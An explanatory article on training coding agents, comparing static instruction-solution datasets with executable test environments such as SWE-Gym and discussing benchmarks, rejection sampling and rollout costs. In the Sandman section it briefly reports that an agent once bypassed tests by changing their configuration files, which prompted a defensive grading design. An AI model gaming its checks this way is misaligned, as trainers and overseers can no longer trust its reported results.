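# Executable, verifiable environments versus static instruction-solution datasets for training coding agents

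## Coding agents and the data they learn from

A coding agent is a language model that works on a codebase by repeatedly issuing a command or edit and reading the result, until it submits a finished change. Developers train such agents on two broad kinds of data. A static dataset holds fixed pairs of instructions and solutions, with no means of running code or checking a new answer. An executable environment is a codebase with its dependencies installed, where an agent can run commands and tests, and which trainers can reset as often as they like. Environments take much more work to build, and researchers disagree about how far an agent's skill depends on them. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym*, describe the lack of suitable environments as a key barrier. Shen, Tormoen and colleagues (2026), in *SERA*, trained a strong agent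 without using tests to check its training data, and concluded that much of the usual setup is unnecessary.

### The loop and its record

A language model by itself only produces text. To turn it into an agent, developers wrap it in a program called a scaffold, which supplies its tools and prompts, runs the commands it writes and returns the results as new text. SWE-agent, a widely used scaffold, provides tools for viewing files, editing code and running shell commands. The model keeps issuing commands until it submits a patch, which lists the lines of code to add and delete.

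Scaffolds differ in how much they leave to the model. OpenHands provides a terminal and a file editor, and the model plans its own work. Moatless Tools takes the model through a predefined workflow. According to Pan and colleagues, fixed stages such as finding the relevant code and then editing it spare the model long-range planning, but take considerable engineering and may not suit new types of problem.

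A rollout is one complete attempt by an agent at one task, and a trajectory is the record of it: the model's reasoning, its actions and the resulting observations, in order. The 491 successful trajectories that Pan and colleagues collected from two commercial models averaged about 19 turns and 19,000 tokens (the word fragments in which language models read and write). Shen and colleagues note that 32,000 tokens or more is common. In trajectories this long, a model can fail for reasons that have little to do with programming. A model that cannot reliably write its commands in the scaffold's format is useless as an agent, however well it codes. Other models get stuck repeating themselves. Pan and colleagues found that an off-the-shelf model with 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) repeated the same action three times in a row in 29.4% of its attempts on a standard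 benchmark.

### Learning by imitation and by reward

Supervised fine-tuning takes a model already trained on a vast body of text and trains it further on chosen examples. The model predicts each example token by token, and training adjusts its parameters to make that text more probable. This requires only text to imitate. For a coding agent, the text may be a finished patch or a whole trajectory. The trajectory often comes from a stronger model, the teacher, and a smaller student model learns to reproduce the teacher's way of working. Students sometimes slightly outdo their teachers, but Shen and colleagues expect the teacher's ability to limit the student's in most cases.

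In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own attempts at a task. Each attempt receives a score, called the reward, and training makes the choices in high-scoring attempts more probable and those in low-scoring attempts less probable. The model is not limited by a teacher's ability, which is why Shen and colleagues think reinforcement learning may be the only way forward for the very strongest models, although they chose imitation for their own. The method works poorly for a weak model, because nearly all its attempts fail and there is little success to reinforce. It also requires a great many attempts and, above all, a way to score answers that nobody has seen before. With a static dataset, a new answer can be scored only by its similarity to the stored one.

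### How static datasets come about

The simplest static datasets are generated directly by a language model. CodeAlpaca, for example, holds 20,000 coding instructions that ChatGPT generated from 21 seed tasks. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *OpenCodeInterpreter*, used similar collections to build a more elaborate dataset, Code-Feedback, which has 66,383 entries by Pan and colleagues' count. Zheng's team pooled 287,000 queries from four open collections, had a language model rate each query and its answer for complexity on a scale of one to five, and kept those rated four or five. From the remaining 156,000 single-turn pairs, they made about 16,600 conversations by joining similar pairs and another 51,000 by simulation. In the simulation, GPT-3.5 wrote a first answer, the simulator ran the code, and GPT-4 received the output and wrote a follow-up, for up to three rounds or until GPT-4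 considered the solution correct. GPT-4 then acted as a user commenting on, say, efficiency or clarity, and refined its answer in response.

Zheng and colleagues ran code while making Code-Feedback, and the dataset includes the resulting error messages. A model can learn from these transcripts that a certain error led to a certain repair, but it cannot use them to try a different repair and see what happens. In the simulated conversations, GPT-4 judged when an answer was good enough, without any tests to check it.

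Even transcripts of feedback seem to be useful training data. Zheng and colleagues tested several models on HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short, self-contained programming problems, first with one try and then with a second after the model had seen the results of running its code. The average score of Magicoder-S, which had learned from single-turn pairs, fell from 76.3% to 75.3% with the second try. Their own model, which they fine-tuned from the same starting model on a mixture of single-turn pairs and Code-Feedback, rose from 75.1% to 81.9%. The comparison is not conclusive, because DeepSeek's own instruction-tuned version of that starting model gained nearly as much (73.5% to 80.2%) without Code-Feedback.

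The 19,008 entries in the training split of SWE-bench are closer to what an agent faces than Code-Feedback's standalone problems. They come from GitHub, a website where open-source projects keep their code in repositories. Users report faults or ask for features in issues, and developers propose changes in pull requests. For the training split, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *SWE-bench*, paired issues with the pull requests that resolved them in 37 popular Python repositories. The benchmark itself draws on 12 other repositories. For it, they kept only pull requests that changed the project's tests, and only if the code installed and at least one test went from failing to passing. This reduced about 90,000 pull requests to 2,294 tasks. The training split doesn't require test changes, so it could be much larger, but it lacks working installations of the code. Pan and colleagues later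 gathered 64,689 entries of the same kind from 358 repositories.

Jimenez and colleagues trained models directly on their pairs. The prompt contained instructions, the issue and the relevant code files, and the model learned to produce the reference patch, which was the change the project's developers had made. About 10,000 examples remained after they excluded those above 30,000 tokens. The larger of the two resulting models, SWE-Llama 13B, fixed 0.70% of the benchmark's issues, compared with just under 2% for Anthropic's Claude 2. However, its patches could be applied to the code without error more often, in 53.6% of cases compared with 43.1% for Claude 2. These results are consistent with the model having learned what a patch looks like better than how to work out what it should contain, but the two models differ in too many other ways to be sure.

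### One bug as an instruction and a solution

Suppose a small Python program prints a shop's orders, and a user files this issue:

> **The last order is missing from the printed report.** I have 7 orders and print 3 to a page. The report stops after two pages, and the seventh order never appears. With 6 orders, all of them print.

The report gets its number of pages from a function in another file, `paging.py`. The function divides the number of orders by the page size and throws away the remainder, so seven orders at three to a page come to two pages. A developer repairs it by rounding up:

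```diff
 def page_count(n_orders, page_size):
-    return n_orders // page_size
+    return (n_orders + page_size - 1) // page_size
```

In a dataset like SWE-bench's training split, the instruction would consist only of the issue text and the contents of `paging.py`, and the solution only of the patch. But the issue never mentions `paging.py`, so the developer must have searched for the place where the report gets its page count. The developer probably also printed a report with seven orders to reproduce the fault. The developer may first have thought of adding one to the old result, which gives the correct three pages for seven orders but a blank third page for six, and perhaps noticed the problem only after trying six orders. Pan and colleagues complain that the real training split likewise has the patches but lacks the actions by which developers arrived at them.

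The pair also records only one way to write the answer. Using `math.ceil(n_orders / page_size)`, with Python's `math` module imported, would fix the report just as well, but a model that imitates the pair learns only to make the stored line more probable.

### SWE-bench Verified and the resolve rate

Most experiments on training data for coding agents report their results on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks from August 2024. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the company worked with software engineers to weed out vague descriptions and unfair tests, with three engineers reviewing each of 1,699 original SWE-bench problems. The agent receives the issue text and the codebase as it stood before the fix, but not the tests. After it submits a patch, the evaluators run two groups of tests. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old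 code and pass after a correct fix, while pass-to-pass tests pass both before and after, so they catch damage to the rest of the program. The agent resolves a task only if every test in both groups passes, and the resolve rate is the share of tasks it resolves. Some researchers also use SWE-bench Lite, a selection of 300 tasks that are more self-contained.

SWE-bench Verified is fairly small, and parts of it are easy. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) reports that 161 of Verified's 500 tasks need a change of only one or two lines. If an agent resolves about half of the tasks, its score has a standard error of roughly two percentage points, so two training methods whose scores differ by one point may well be equally good.

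Top scores are now almost at the maximum. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, reports an average of 96.0% over five trials, and a table in R&D World (2026) lists the company's Mythos 5 at 95.5% and Fable 5 at 95.0%. OpenAI had stopped reporting the score in February because models had seen the problems and their solutions in training and many of the tests reject correct solutions. It recommended the harder SWE-bench Pro instead, on which Opus 5 scored 79.2%. However, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) estimates that about 30% of that benchmark's tasks are also broken.

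Published experiments on training data mostly use open models of modest size, which score lower than these. Shen and colleagues' agent reached 54.2% at best. Pan and colleagues trained an agent on trajectories from SWE-Gym, their set of executable tasks, which raised its score by 13.6 points, from 7.0% to 20.6%, before they added any selection among several attempts. Such results are out of date as measures of what coding agents can do, but they are still useful for comparing training methods.

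Such a comparison is valid only if nothing but the training differs, because several other factors also affect the score. One is context length, the amount of text the model can take in at once. Shen and colleagues' agent resolved 49.5% of Verified with a context of 32,000 tokens and 54.2% with 64,000. But more text can also lower the score. In Jimenez and colleagues' tests on the original benchmark, Claude 2 had to write its patch in a single attempt from files found by keyword search, and its score fell from 1.96% to 1.22% as the limit on input rose from 13,000 to 50,000 tokens. It scored 4.8% when given exactly the files that the reference patch edits.

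The scaffold also matters. Deng and colleagues tried Agentless, a popular scaffold, on SWE-Bench Pro. They found that it had trouble with edits across several files and scored low, and ran all their models in SWE-agent. Small settings can also make comparisons unfair. Many scaffolds cut old output to keep a long trajectory within the context limit. Earlier researchers used slightly different rules for this, so Shen and colleagues turned it off. Results also depend on the base model, meaning the model before the training in question. Pan and colleagues ran their experiment on the 7, 14 and 32 billion parameter versions of the same open model, and the resolve rate rose with size.

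## What an executable environment adds to a task

So far the paging bug consists of an issue and a patch. Before an agent can work on it, someone has to install the shop's program and its dependencies (the outside libraries it needs), make every attempt start from the same state, and supply tests to check the result. All of this usually goes in a container, an isolated set of files and programs that a computer can run as though it were a separate machine.

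### States, actions and a way back to the start

*Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (Golubev, Trofimova et al., 2025) formally describes the agent's interaction with the environment as a partially observable Markov decision process. The state is everything inside the machine, including the files, the source code and the running processes. An action is a command that the model writes. An observation is what comes back, normally the printed output and an exit code, a number that indicates whether the command succeeded. The first observation is the text of the issue. Each command can change the state, but the agent never sees the whole state, so it has to choose its next command based on its earlier actions and their results. The reward is 0 after every step except the last, when it is 1 if the patch passes the tests and 0 otherwise.

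An environment also needs a way to undo whatever an agent has broken. *Gym-Anything* (2026), which covers desktop software, defines a task as a starting state, an instruction and a verification function, and resets the environment to the starting state at the beginning of every attempt. Its verification function scores the whole trajectory, so it could in principle penalise an agent for how it did the task. Verifiers for coding agents normally check only the agent's final code.

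An executable environment for a coding agent has a set of possible states, a set of actions, the observations those actions produce, a rule for how actions change the state, a reset to one fixed starting state, and a verifier that maps the final state to pass or fail. Barber and Denain, who interviewed people at AI companies and their suppliers for the research group Epoch AI, use the word more narrowly. They count the instruction and the grader as the task and everything around them as the environment, but note that usage varies. The distinction rarely matters in coding, because one environment usually holds one task.

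### The paging bug as a runnable task

Suppose the developer's pull request also added two tests:

```python
def test_seven_orders():
    assert page_count(7, 3) == 3

def test_six_orders():
    assert page_count(6, 3) == 2
```

Jimenez and colleagues sort such tests by running them twice, first on the old code and then with the reference patch applied. The old function returns 2 for seven orders, so `test_seven_orders` fails the first time and is a fail-to-pass test. `test_six_orders` passes both times and is a pass-to-pass test. Tests that fail both times, or that pass only before the patch, don't count toward the verdict. If the first run fails with a missing import or attribute error, they discard the task, since its tests may depend on a name the developer invented that no agent could guess. Their average task has about nine fail-to-pass tests.

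An agent that takes on the paging bug sees neither test. It might search the codebase for the word "page", find `paging.py` and read the division there. To confirm that the division is wrong, it runs the function with seven orders and gets 2. It adds one to the result and runs the function again, which now returns 3. If the agent submitted this change, `test_seven_orders` would pass but `test_six_orders` would fail, because six orders now also give three pages. The attempt would fail, with no partial credit for the test that passed. Suppose instead that the agent tries six orders before submitting, notices the extra page and switches to `math.ceil(n_orders / page_size)`. Both tests pass and the attempt receives a 1, even though the developer wrote the line differently.

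The verifier can run in a separate container from the one where the agent worked. *Sandman* (Yan, Wang et al., 2026) describes a service that Amazon runs for training coding agents. When an agent stops, the trainer extracts its patch and applies it in a second container started from the same image (the stored template of a container), then restores the official tests and runs them. The patch leaves out any changes to the tests' configuration files, because an earlier agent had used such a file to bypass the tests.

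### Responses, verdicts and fresh attempts

The environment provided three things that the issue and patch alone can't. While the agent worked, its commands returned output, such as the surplus page for six orders. When it finished, the tests showed whether its solution passed. Afterwards, the trainer can restore the starting state and have the same agent, or another one, try again.

Responses during the work, a verdict at the end and the chance to make a fresh attempt can each exist without the others. When a model writes a whole program in one go and the trainer then tests it, there is a verdict but no response along the way. Golubev and colleagues note that most reinforcement learning on language models had taken this form, and they call it a degenerate case of interaction, in which the environment gives no feedback. In *From SWE-ZERO to SWE-HERO*, Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) let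 a teacher model work in full containers and kept about 13,200 trajectories whether or not the teacher had solved the task, so their students learned from real responses without a verdict. Shen and colleagues also trained their SERA agent without test verdicts. A file of old trajectories can have both responses and verdicts and still not allow a fresh attempt, as happens when someone downloads the text of the 491 successes that Pan and colleagues collected but not the containers.

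Fresh attempts at a task are of little use on their own. Any model can answer the same prompt twice, but without a verdict on the answers there is no way to tell which to keep. Fresh attempts are hard to provide only when commands change the environment's state, because each attempt must start without the changes made by earlier ones. Git, the version control program most projects use, can restore the project's files, but Yan and colleagues warn that its reset and clean commands do not restore the whole environment. An attempt may also have changed installed packages, home directories or system settings, or left processes running.

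Before Amazon's service reuses a container for grading, it checks the container against a record made at the start. If it cannot undo the changes it finds, it deletes the container. On SWE-bench Verified, only 8 of 64,199 checks required a new container. On SWE-Gym tasks, 23.7% did, often because running the tests had rebuilt parts of the program.

Verdicts also depend on more than the patch. Yan and colleagues ran the reference patches for all 500 Verified tasks under different conditions, and 15 passed under some conditions but failed under others. For 11 of these, the verdict changed when the container had no internet access. It is therefore a slight simplification to say that the verifier checks only the final state of the code, because the network, the memory limit and even the time zone are also part of the environment.

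The environment's responses can also mislead. *Belayer* (2026), a paper on recovering from failures during training, describes an infrastructure fault that looked to the agent like a memory problem in the task. The agent changed its next action accordingly and never exposed the real bug. A trajectory like this is worse than a lost one because a model may learn from it.

### Borderline cases

Much of the data in use falls between a stored pair and a full environment. The table sorts the main types by what they offer.

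| Training data | Responses during the work | Verdict on a new answer | Fresh attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issue and reference patch | None | None | Yes, nothing to reset |
| Saved trajectory without its container | Recorded only | None | No |
| Competitive programming problem with tests | None, unless the model may run drafts | Tests | Yes, nothing to reset |
| Codebase with search and editing commands, no dependencies | File contents and search results | None | Yes, after a reset |
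| Container whose tests nobody uses | Full | Available but unused | Yes, after a reset |
| Pull request with a computed reward | None | Likeness to the reference patch | Yes, nothing to reset |
| Learned model in place of the container | Real for files, predicted for running code | Predicted | Yes, after a reset |
| Container with tests | Full | Tests | Yes, after a reset |

Competitive programming problems come closest to a full environment without being one. APPS, a collection of 10,000 such problems, requires self-contained programs, which a trainer can test with little more than an interpreter. As in SWE-bench, running the tests determines whether a solution passes. A trainer can also let the model run a draft and see the result before it answers. But the problems don't include a codebase. An average SWE-bench task has about 3,000 files, not counting tests, and about 438,000 lines of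 code. An agent must find the few relevant lines before it can change them, and competition problems give it no practice in that.

The codebase without dependencies has the opposite strengths. For their SWE-Zero data, Ludwig and colleagues gave the teacher model the repository and the same general-purpose container for every task, and forbade it to run Python, the tests or any installer. *SWE-Master* (2026) sorts an agent's commands into navigation, editing and execution. In these terms, the teacher got real responses to navigation and editing commands but none to execution commands. In the paging bug, the agent could still find `paging.py` and read the division, but it would have to work out by reasoning alone that adding one gives the wrong result for six orders. That is easy in this case, but Ludwig and colleagues concede that it is harder with faults such as race conditions, which depend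 on the timing of parallel processes and may show only when the program runs.

Even if nobody uses the tests in a container, the agent can still run the program and check its work by writing and running its own tests. This set-up is easy to confuse with SWE-Zero's because neither tests the agent's final solution, but in SWE-Zero the agent cannot run the program.

Pull requests can also supply a reward without any environment. Golubev and colleagues describe SWE-RL, a reinforcement learning project in which the model writes a complete patch in one pass. Without running code, a trainer can only score a patch by its similarity to the reference patch, and that score may be badly wrong for a short fix. The text-comparison routine in Python's standard library gives identical lines a score of 1. Compared with the developer's line for the paging bug, the faulty `return n_orders // page_size + 1`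 scores 0.72, while the correct line with `math.ceil` scores 0.67. This invented example shows that similarity and test results measure different things, but not how often similarity favors the wrong patch or whether such a reward is good enough on average.

The hardest case is a learned model that imitates the container's output. *SWE-World* (Sun, Song and colleagues, 2026) keeps a real file system, so searches and edits have exact results. But when the agent runs code, a language model predicts the program's output and exit code. This model receives the agent's current changes, the command, the relevant code and the reference patch, which stays hidden from the agent. At the end of the attempt, another model uses the fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass tests to predict a test report and give a verdict. The better version's verdicts agreed with the real tests on 77% of attempts.

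The agent interacts with the simulated environment in the same way as with a real one, and a trainer can reset it and start again. But it is not an executable environment, because no code runs and the verdict is a guess about what the tests would show. It also depends on real environments, since Sun and colleagues trained both models on records from working containers.

### Four layers and what they cost

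Behind most of these cases lies a choice about how much of a machine to set up. Ludwig and colleagues distinguish four layers, which Sun and colleagues had set out two months earlier in almost the same words:

- The file system holds the repository's files and directories, which the agent must read and change. It costs little more than the space to store them.
- The terminal adds general commands for listing, searching and displaying files. These are standard tools and work on any repository.
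- The sandbox joins the two in a controlled setting where an agent can explore and edit. One image serves every task, but it lacks what the program needs in order to run.
- The task-specific container adds the dependencies, so that the program and its tests run. It needs separate preparation for each repository, and often for each version.

The last layer takes nearly all the time, computation and storage. Ludwig and colleagues gathered more than 180,000 tasks from public datasets, but only about 13,500, or 7.5%, came with a container. Pan and colleagues spent roughly 200 hours of their own time (about five minutes per task) and 10,000 hours of processor time to get 2,438 tasks running. Their images take up 6 terabytes, or 2.5 gigabytes per task.

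The storage that executable environments need depends heavily on how their builders organise them. According to figures compiled in *SWE-MiniSandbox* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026), the dataset SWE-smith fits 50,000 tasks into 295 gigabytes, or about 6 megabytes each, because many tasks share an environment image.

Yuan and colleagues also show that an executable environment does not need a container. They install each task's Python dependencies in a separate folder, typically about 100 megabytes, and use standard Linux features to keep a running task from accessing files outside its own directory. Preparing an environment this way took about 24 seconds, compared with 89 seconds for a container. They trained two small models by reinforcement learning under each system. With containers, the models' scores on SWE-bench Verified rose by 3.4 and 4.6 points, and without them by 3.4 and 4.8. The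 top layer therefore differs from the sandbox in its installed dependencies, and the container is only the most common way to package them. The method suits ordinary Python projects best, and Yuan and colleagues would still use containers for software with strict operating system requirements.

### What rollouts cost to run

Every rollout has to start its environment, send it commands and clean up afterwards. *The Rollout Infrastructure Tax in Coding-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Graviet, Pešut et al., 2026) measures this overhead separately from the time spent running the model and computing rewards. The overhead is the sum of the time to create an environment, the time until it is ready, the time for each action and the delays from coordination software. The first two occur once per rollout, so they take up a larger share of short rollouts.

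Graviet and colleagues ran the same fixed sequences of commands on single containers, a commercial sandbox-hosting service, containers managed by Kubernetes (a system that spreads containers over many machines) and cloud virtual machines, repeating each measurement 100 times. For a trivial command, the time to a first result differed by a factor of up to 110, with the hosted service fastest and the virtual machines slowest. When the job included copying a repository, applying a patch and running tests, the hosted service and the virtual machines differed by a factor of only about 1.9.

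A rollout of 150 actions took 23.4 seconds on the fastest system and 42.5 on the slowest. For a million such rollouts, Graviet and colleagues project 6,495 and 11,811 worker-hours, where a worker is one machine running one rollout at a time. An extra tenth of a second per action would add 4,167 worker-hours. Graviet and colleagues all work at Daytona, a company that provides hosted sandboxes, so they have an interest in the finding that such services start fastest. They also fixed their commands in advance, whereas real agents issue more varied ones.

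These totals leave out the time an environment spends waiting. In samples from Amazon's training runs, Yan and colleagues found that sandboxes spent 74% to 91% of their time waiting for the model to produce its next action. Their memory and processors stay reserved throughout, so a trainer pays for several times as many hours as the commands need.

Even so, running the sandboxes costs little compared with running the models. Over two weeks in October 2026, Amazon's service created 3.13 million sandboxes for 122 training runs. Yan and colleagues estimate that, for three of the four groups of runs, the sandboxes cost 1.7% to 4.0% as much as the graphics processors (GPUs) that ran the models, at list prices.

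Delay is the larger burden. In *RollArt*, Gao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) timed the training of an 8-billion-parameter model on software tasks, using 32 GPUs. A normal round of training took 366 seconds, of which starting the environments took 15% and generating the model's output took 54%. When some environments failed to respond in time, the average round took 513 seconds, and starting and resetting environments took 78% of the rollout time. On the cluster where Gao and colleagues trained a much larger model, failures occurred about once every ten rounds.

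Demand for sandboxes also comes in bursts. When two of Amazon's runs started together, they requested 132 sandboxes in one second, compared with an average of 1.8 per second for that group of runs. In another group, 12 of 39 runs had trouble getting sandboxes, and only 69.5% of all recorded starts in the group obtained one.

Running the tests also takes time. On the rollouts that held up training, Yan and colleagues attribute 8% to 11% of the time in each training step to testing when the trainer used one test suite, and 38% when it used two.

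## Sampling many attempts and keeping those that pass

The static pair for the paging bug leaves out how the developer reached the answer. A trainer can instead record a strong model as it works on the issue and use a verifier to identify which recordings end in a working fix.

Once the two tests run, the trainer can have an agent attempt the bug ten times and grade every attempt. Suppose three pass. One uses `math.ceil`. Another writes `-(-n_orders // page_size)`, which also rounds up in Python. The third adds one, notices that six orders produce a blank page, and ends with the same line the developer wrote. One issue has now produced three different complete trajectories, and more attempts would produce more. But a pass does not guarantee a correct fix. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) audited SWE-Gym in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* and found that about a quarter of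 the passing patches were wrong.

### Rejection sampling fine-tuning

The usual way to train on such attempts is rejection sampling fine-tuning:

1. The trainer picks a model to attempt the tasks. This can be a stronger teacher or the very model in training, in which case the trajectories are on-policy.
2. The model attempts each task several times, always from the same starting state. A setting called temperature controls how much chance enters the choice of each token. At zero the attempts come out nearly identical, so trainers usually raise it.
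3. The tests grade each final patch, and the trainer discards every attempt that fails.
4. The trainer may thin out the rest, for example by limiting how many trajectories come from one task.
5. The student learns to reproduce the remaining trajectories by supervised fine-tuning. The trainer can then start again with the improved model.

In the fifth step, training lowers a quantity called the loss. Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues (2026), in *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning*, use a form that comes to this:

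loss = − Σ w × log P(token | all earlier text)

The sum runs over every token the agent wrote in the kept trajectories, and P is the probability the student assigns to that token. Command output is part of the earlier text but adds nothing to the loss, because the student has to learn which commands to write, not what the terminal will print. Each step of a trajectory has a weight w, which ordinary rejection sampling fine-tuning always sets to 1. Setting w to 0 masks a step, so the step remains in the text the student receives but the student does not learn to imitate it.

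Slinko and colleagues also measured how much discarding failed attempts helps. They took 5,000 trajectories that passed and 5,000 that failed from a public collection. A 32-billion-parameter model resolved 28.5% of SWE-bench Verified when trained on all 10,000 and 30.9% when trained only on the successes, averaged over seven evaluations. Models trained on the same data with different random seeds could differ by about 1.1 points, so the gain is probably real but not large. In *SWE-Dev* (2025), rejection sampling fine-tuning outperformed KTO and OREO, two algorithms that can also learn from failures.

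### How many attempts a task needs

If an agent solves a task with probability p on each of k independent attempts, all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success, and so of at least one trajectory to train on, is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^k.

| Chance per attempt (p) | 4 attempts | 8 attempts | 16 attempts | 30 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 18.5% | 33.7% | 56.0% | 78.5% |
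| 0.2 | 59.0% | 83.2% | 97.2% | 99.9% |
| 0.5 | 93.8% | 99.6% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

To have a 90% chance of at least one success, a trainer needs 4 attempts if each attempt succeeds with probability p = 0.5, 11 if p = 0.2 and 45 if p = 0.05. Repeated sampling can therefore produce training data from tasks the agent nearly always fails, but not from tasks where p is zero. Each success takes 20 attempts on average at p = 0.05, compared with 2 at p = 0.5.

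The formula applies to one task at a time, and using an average success rate across tasks gives badly wrong answers. The agent that Pan and colleagues trained resolved 20.6% of SWE-bench Verified with one attempt per task. If every task had a 20.6% chance of being solved, 16 attempts per task would solve 97.5% of them, but the agent solved only 42.8%, because it solved some tasks nearly every time and others not once in 16 attempts.

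### How SWE-Gym came about

This kind of training on real software projects started with SWE-Gym, which Pan and colleagues first released in December 2024. They selected Python repositories on GitHub created before July 2022 with more than 500 stars (users' bookmarks), 500 pull requests and 100 contributors. This left 358 repositories, which supplied 64,689 raw issues.

To make tasks run, Pan and colleagues concentrated on 11 repositories with many issues. They grouped the issues by software version so that several could share one installation, and worked out the dependencies from each project's configuration files, test scripts and documentation. They kept a task only if the code passed more tests with the reference patch than without it. After about 200 hours of human work, they had 2,438 runnable tasks, under 4% of the raw collection. This percentage does not measure how many of the issues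 could be made to run, because the team did not try to install the other 347 repositories.

None of SWE-Gym's 11 repositories appears in SWE-bench. Its tasks seem harder than SWE-bench's because the average reference patch changes 70 lines, compared with 33 in SWE-bench. SWE-Gym Lite, a subset of 230 easier tasks, is meant for quick experiments.

Two commercial models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, provided the trajectories. Claude solved 67 of the Lite tasks in one pass, while GPT-4o solved between 11 and 21 of them in each of its passes. In two passes over all 2,438 tasks, GPT-4o solved 111 and 188. Of 6,048 recorded attempts, 491 (about 8%) succeeded. Pan and colleagues stopped there because of their computing budget, with most tasks still unsolved.

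After fine-tuning on these successes, the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Coder, an open model, rose from 7.0% to 20.6% on SWE-bench Verified and from 3.0% to 15.3% on SWE-bench Lite. On Verified, the 7-billion version rose from 1.8% to 10.6% and the 14-billion version from 4.0% to 16.4%. The largest model also became more persistent. It got stuck repeating itself in 23.8% of its attempts, down from 29.4%, and its attempts lasted 31.6 turns on average, up from 24.6. But it also submitted more patches that changed nothing (13.8% of attempts, up from 9.5%).

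For comparison, Pan and colleagues list SWE-Llama 13B, which was trained on static pairs, at 1.2% on Verified. It is a smaller and older model that writes its patch in one pass, so the gap is weak evidence about the effect of the data alone. The experiment also can't separate the value of the tests from that of imitating two stronger models, because Pan and colleagues did not train a model on the unfiltered attempts.

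### Learning from one's own successes

Pan and colleagues then tried to improve the agent by training on its own successful attempts. The fine-tuned 32-billion-parameter model attempted every SWE-Gym task six times and succeeded 868 times, in roughly 6% of attempts. They trained the original model again on those 868 trajectories and the earlier 491. It scored 8.7% on SWE-bench Lite, compared with 15.3% when trained on the 491 alone. They suspected that the training method was too simple or the base model too weak, but did not establish the cause.

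A second experiment used Moatless Tools, the scaffold with a predefined workflow. The models, initially untrained, went through two rounds of making 30 attempts at each SWE-Gym Lite task and training on the successful ones. The 7-billion-parameter model rose from 7.0% to 10.0% on SWE-bench Lite. The 32-billion-parameter model rose from 19.0% to 19.7%, which is two more tasks out of 300.

This approach draws most of its successes from easy tasks. With 30 attempts each, a task with p = 0.5 yields 15 successful trajectories on average and a task with p = 0.05 yields 1.5, so the student trains mostly on problems it can already solve. In Pan and colleagues' counts, the 7-billion-parameter model collected 172 successes on 36 tasks. Ten of these tasks had one success and six had two, so the other 20 tasks supplied 150 of the trajectories.

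To address this, they capped the number of trajectories per task, keeping those with the fewest turns. With a cap of two, the tasks in the example would contribute 2.0 and 1.2 trajectories on average instead of 15 and 1.5. The table shows how different caps affected the 7-billion-parameter model.

| Cap per task | Trajectories | Resolve rate on SWE-bench Lite |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 0 | 7.0% |
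| 1 | 36 | 9.0% |
| 2 | 62 | 9.7% |
| 3 | 82 | 7.7% |
| None | 172 | 9.3% |

Pan and colleagues chose a cap of two, but the difference between 9.7% and 9.3% is only one task, and the drop at three suggests that chance caused much of the variation. A better argument for the cap is that training on 62 trajectories worked as well as training on 172 and took less time.

Later researchers had more success with self-generated trajectories, particularly when the model was initially bad at using the scaffold. Golubev and colleagues ran a 72-billion-parameter model ten times on each of 7,249 tasks and kept the 6,548 trajectories that passed, about 9% of the attempts. One round of fine-tuning on these raised the model's score on SWE-bench Verified from 11.4% to 20.5% without a teacher model. Before fine-tuning, the model's main weakness was badly formatted commands, and they masked the turns that had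 caused formatting errors, so much of the gain may come from learning to use the scaffold properly. Reinforcement learning then raised the score to 39.0%.

A model that has already learned this from a teacher seems to gain less. In *Hindsight Hint Distillation*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) used SWE-Gym's tasks to train two larger models that had already been trained on a stronger model's successful trajectories. Three rounds of ordinary rejection sampling fine-tuning, with two attempts per task in each round, raised one model's score on Verified from 43.0% to 44.0% and the other's from 35.2% to 38.0%. These are the best results from three checkpoints (saved versions of the model), so even these small gains may be overstated.

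Wang and colleagues did better by giving the models hints on tasks they had failed. Another language model compared each failed attempt with the reference solution and wrote a hint, usually a single sentence or phrase. The agent then tried again with the hint at the start of its instructions, and its successful attempts joined the training data. The two models reached 51.2% and 42.0% without hints during evaluation. In the formula, a hint raises p on the tasks that ordinary sampling leaves out. The method also uses the solution from a static instruction-solution pair, because the hint is based on it. It isn't purely self-improvement, because a separate model writes the hints, but that model scored lower on Verified than the agents it helped.

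The timing of the hint also mattered. In a variant that inserted the hint partway through the attempt, the first model reached only 47.2%. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference partly to wasted early steps and partly to training text that no longer matched what the model would write by itself.

*Socratic-SWE* (2026) goes further by training the agent without any existing set of tasks. Its score on Verified rose by 3.6, 5.8 and 7.8 points over three rounds, to 50.4%. Two competing self-play methods peaked in the second round and then declined, which the paper attributes to a lack of validation by running code.

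### What in a trajectory teaches

A trajectory contains reasoning, commands and their results, which may not be equally useful to a student model. To test the reasoning, Shen and colleagues used trajectories from SERA, their project that does not use test verdicts. They trained a 32-billion-parameter model on 4,200 trajectories from the open model GLM-4.5-Air, once with the trajectories intact and once with the reasoning text removed, leaving only the commands. The model scored 41.0% on SWE-bench Verified when trained with the reasoning (standard deviation 1.31 points over three random seeds) and 23.0% when trained without it.

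Shen and colleagues did not repeat the second run, although they warn against relying on single seeds. But standard deviations in their experiments ranged from 0.5 to 3.0 points, so chance is very unlikely to explain an 18-point gap. They report a score of 24.4% for the untrained model, so training on thousands of correctly formatted commands without reasoning apparently taught it nothing useful on balance.

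The result has two possible explanations. The reasoning may contain knowledge the student can't work out from the commands, such as why the agent opened one file and not another. Alternatively, training on bare commands may have damaged the student's existing ability by teaching it to act without reasoning first. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations. In either case, a trainer needs a teacher whose reasoning is available, and many commercial providers hide it. Shen and colleagues found GLM-4.5-Air a much better teacher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, although the two score about the same on the benchmark. They suspect that GLM-4.5-Air's longer, more detailed reasoning partly explains the difference.

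### Leaving out the mistakes

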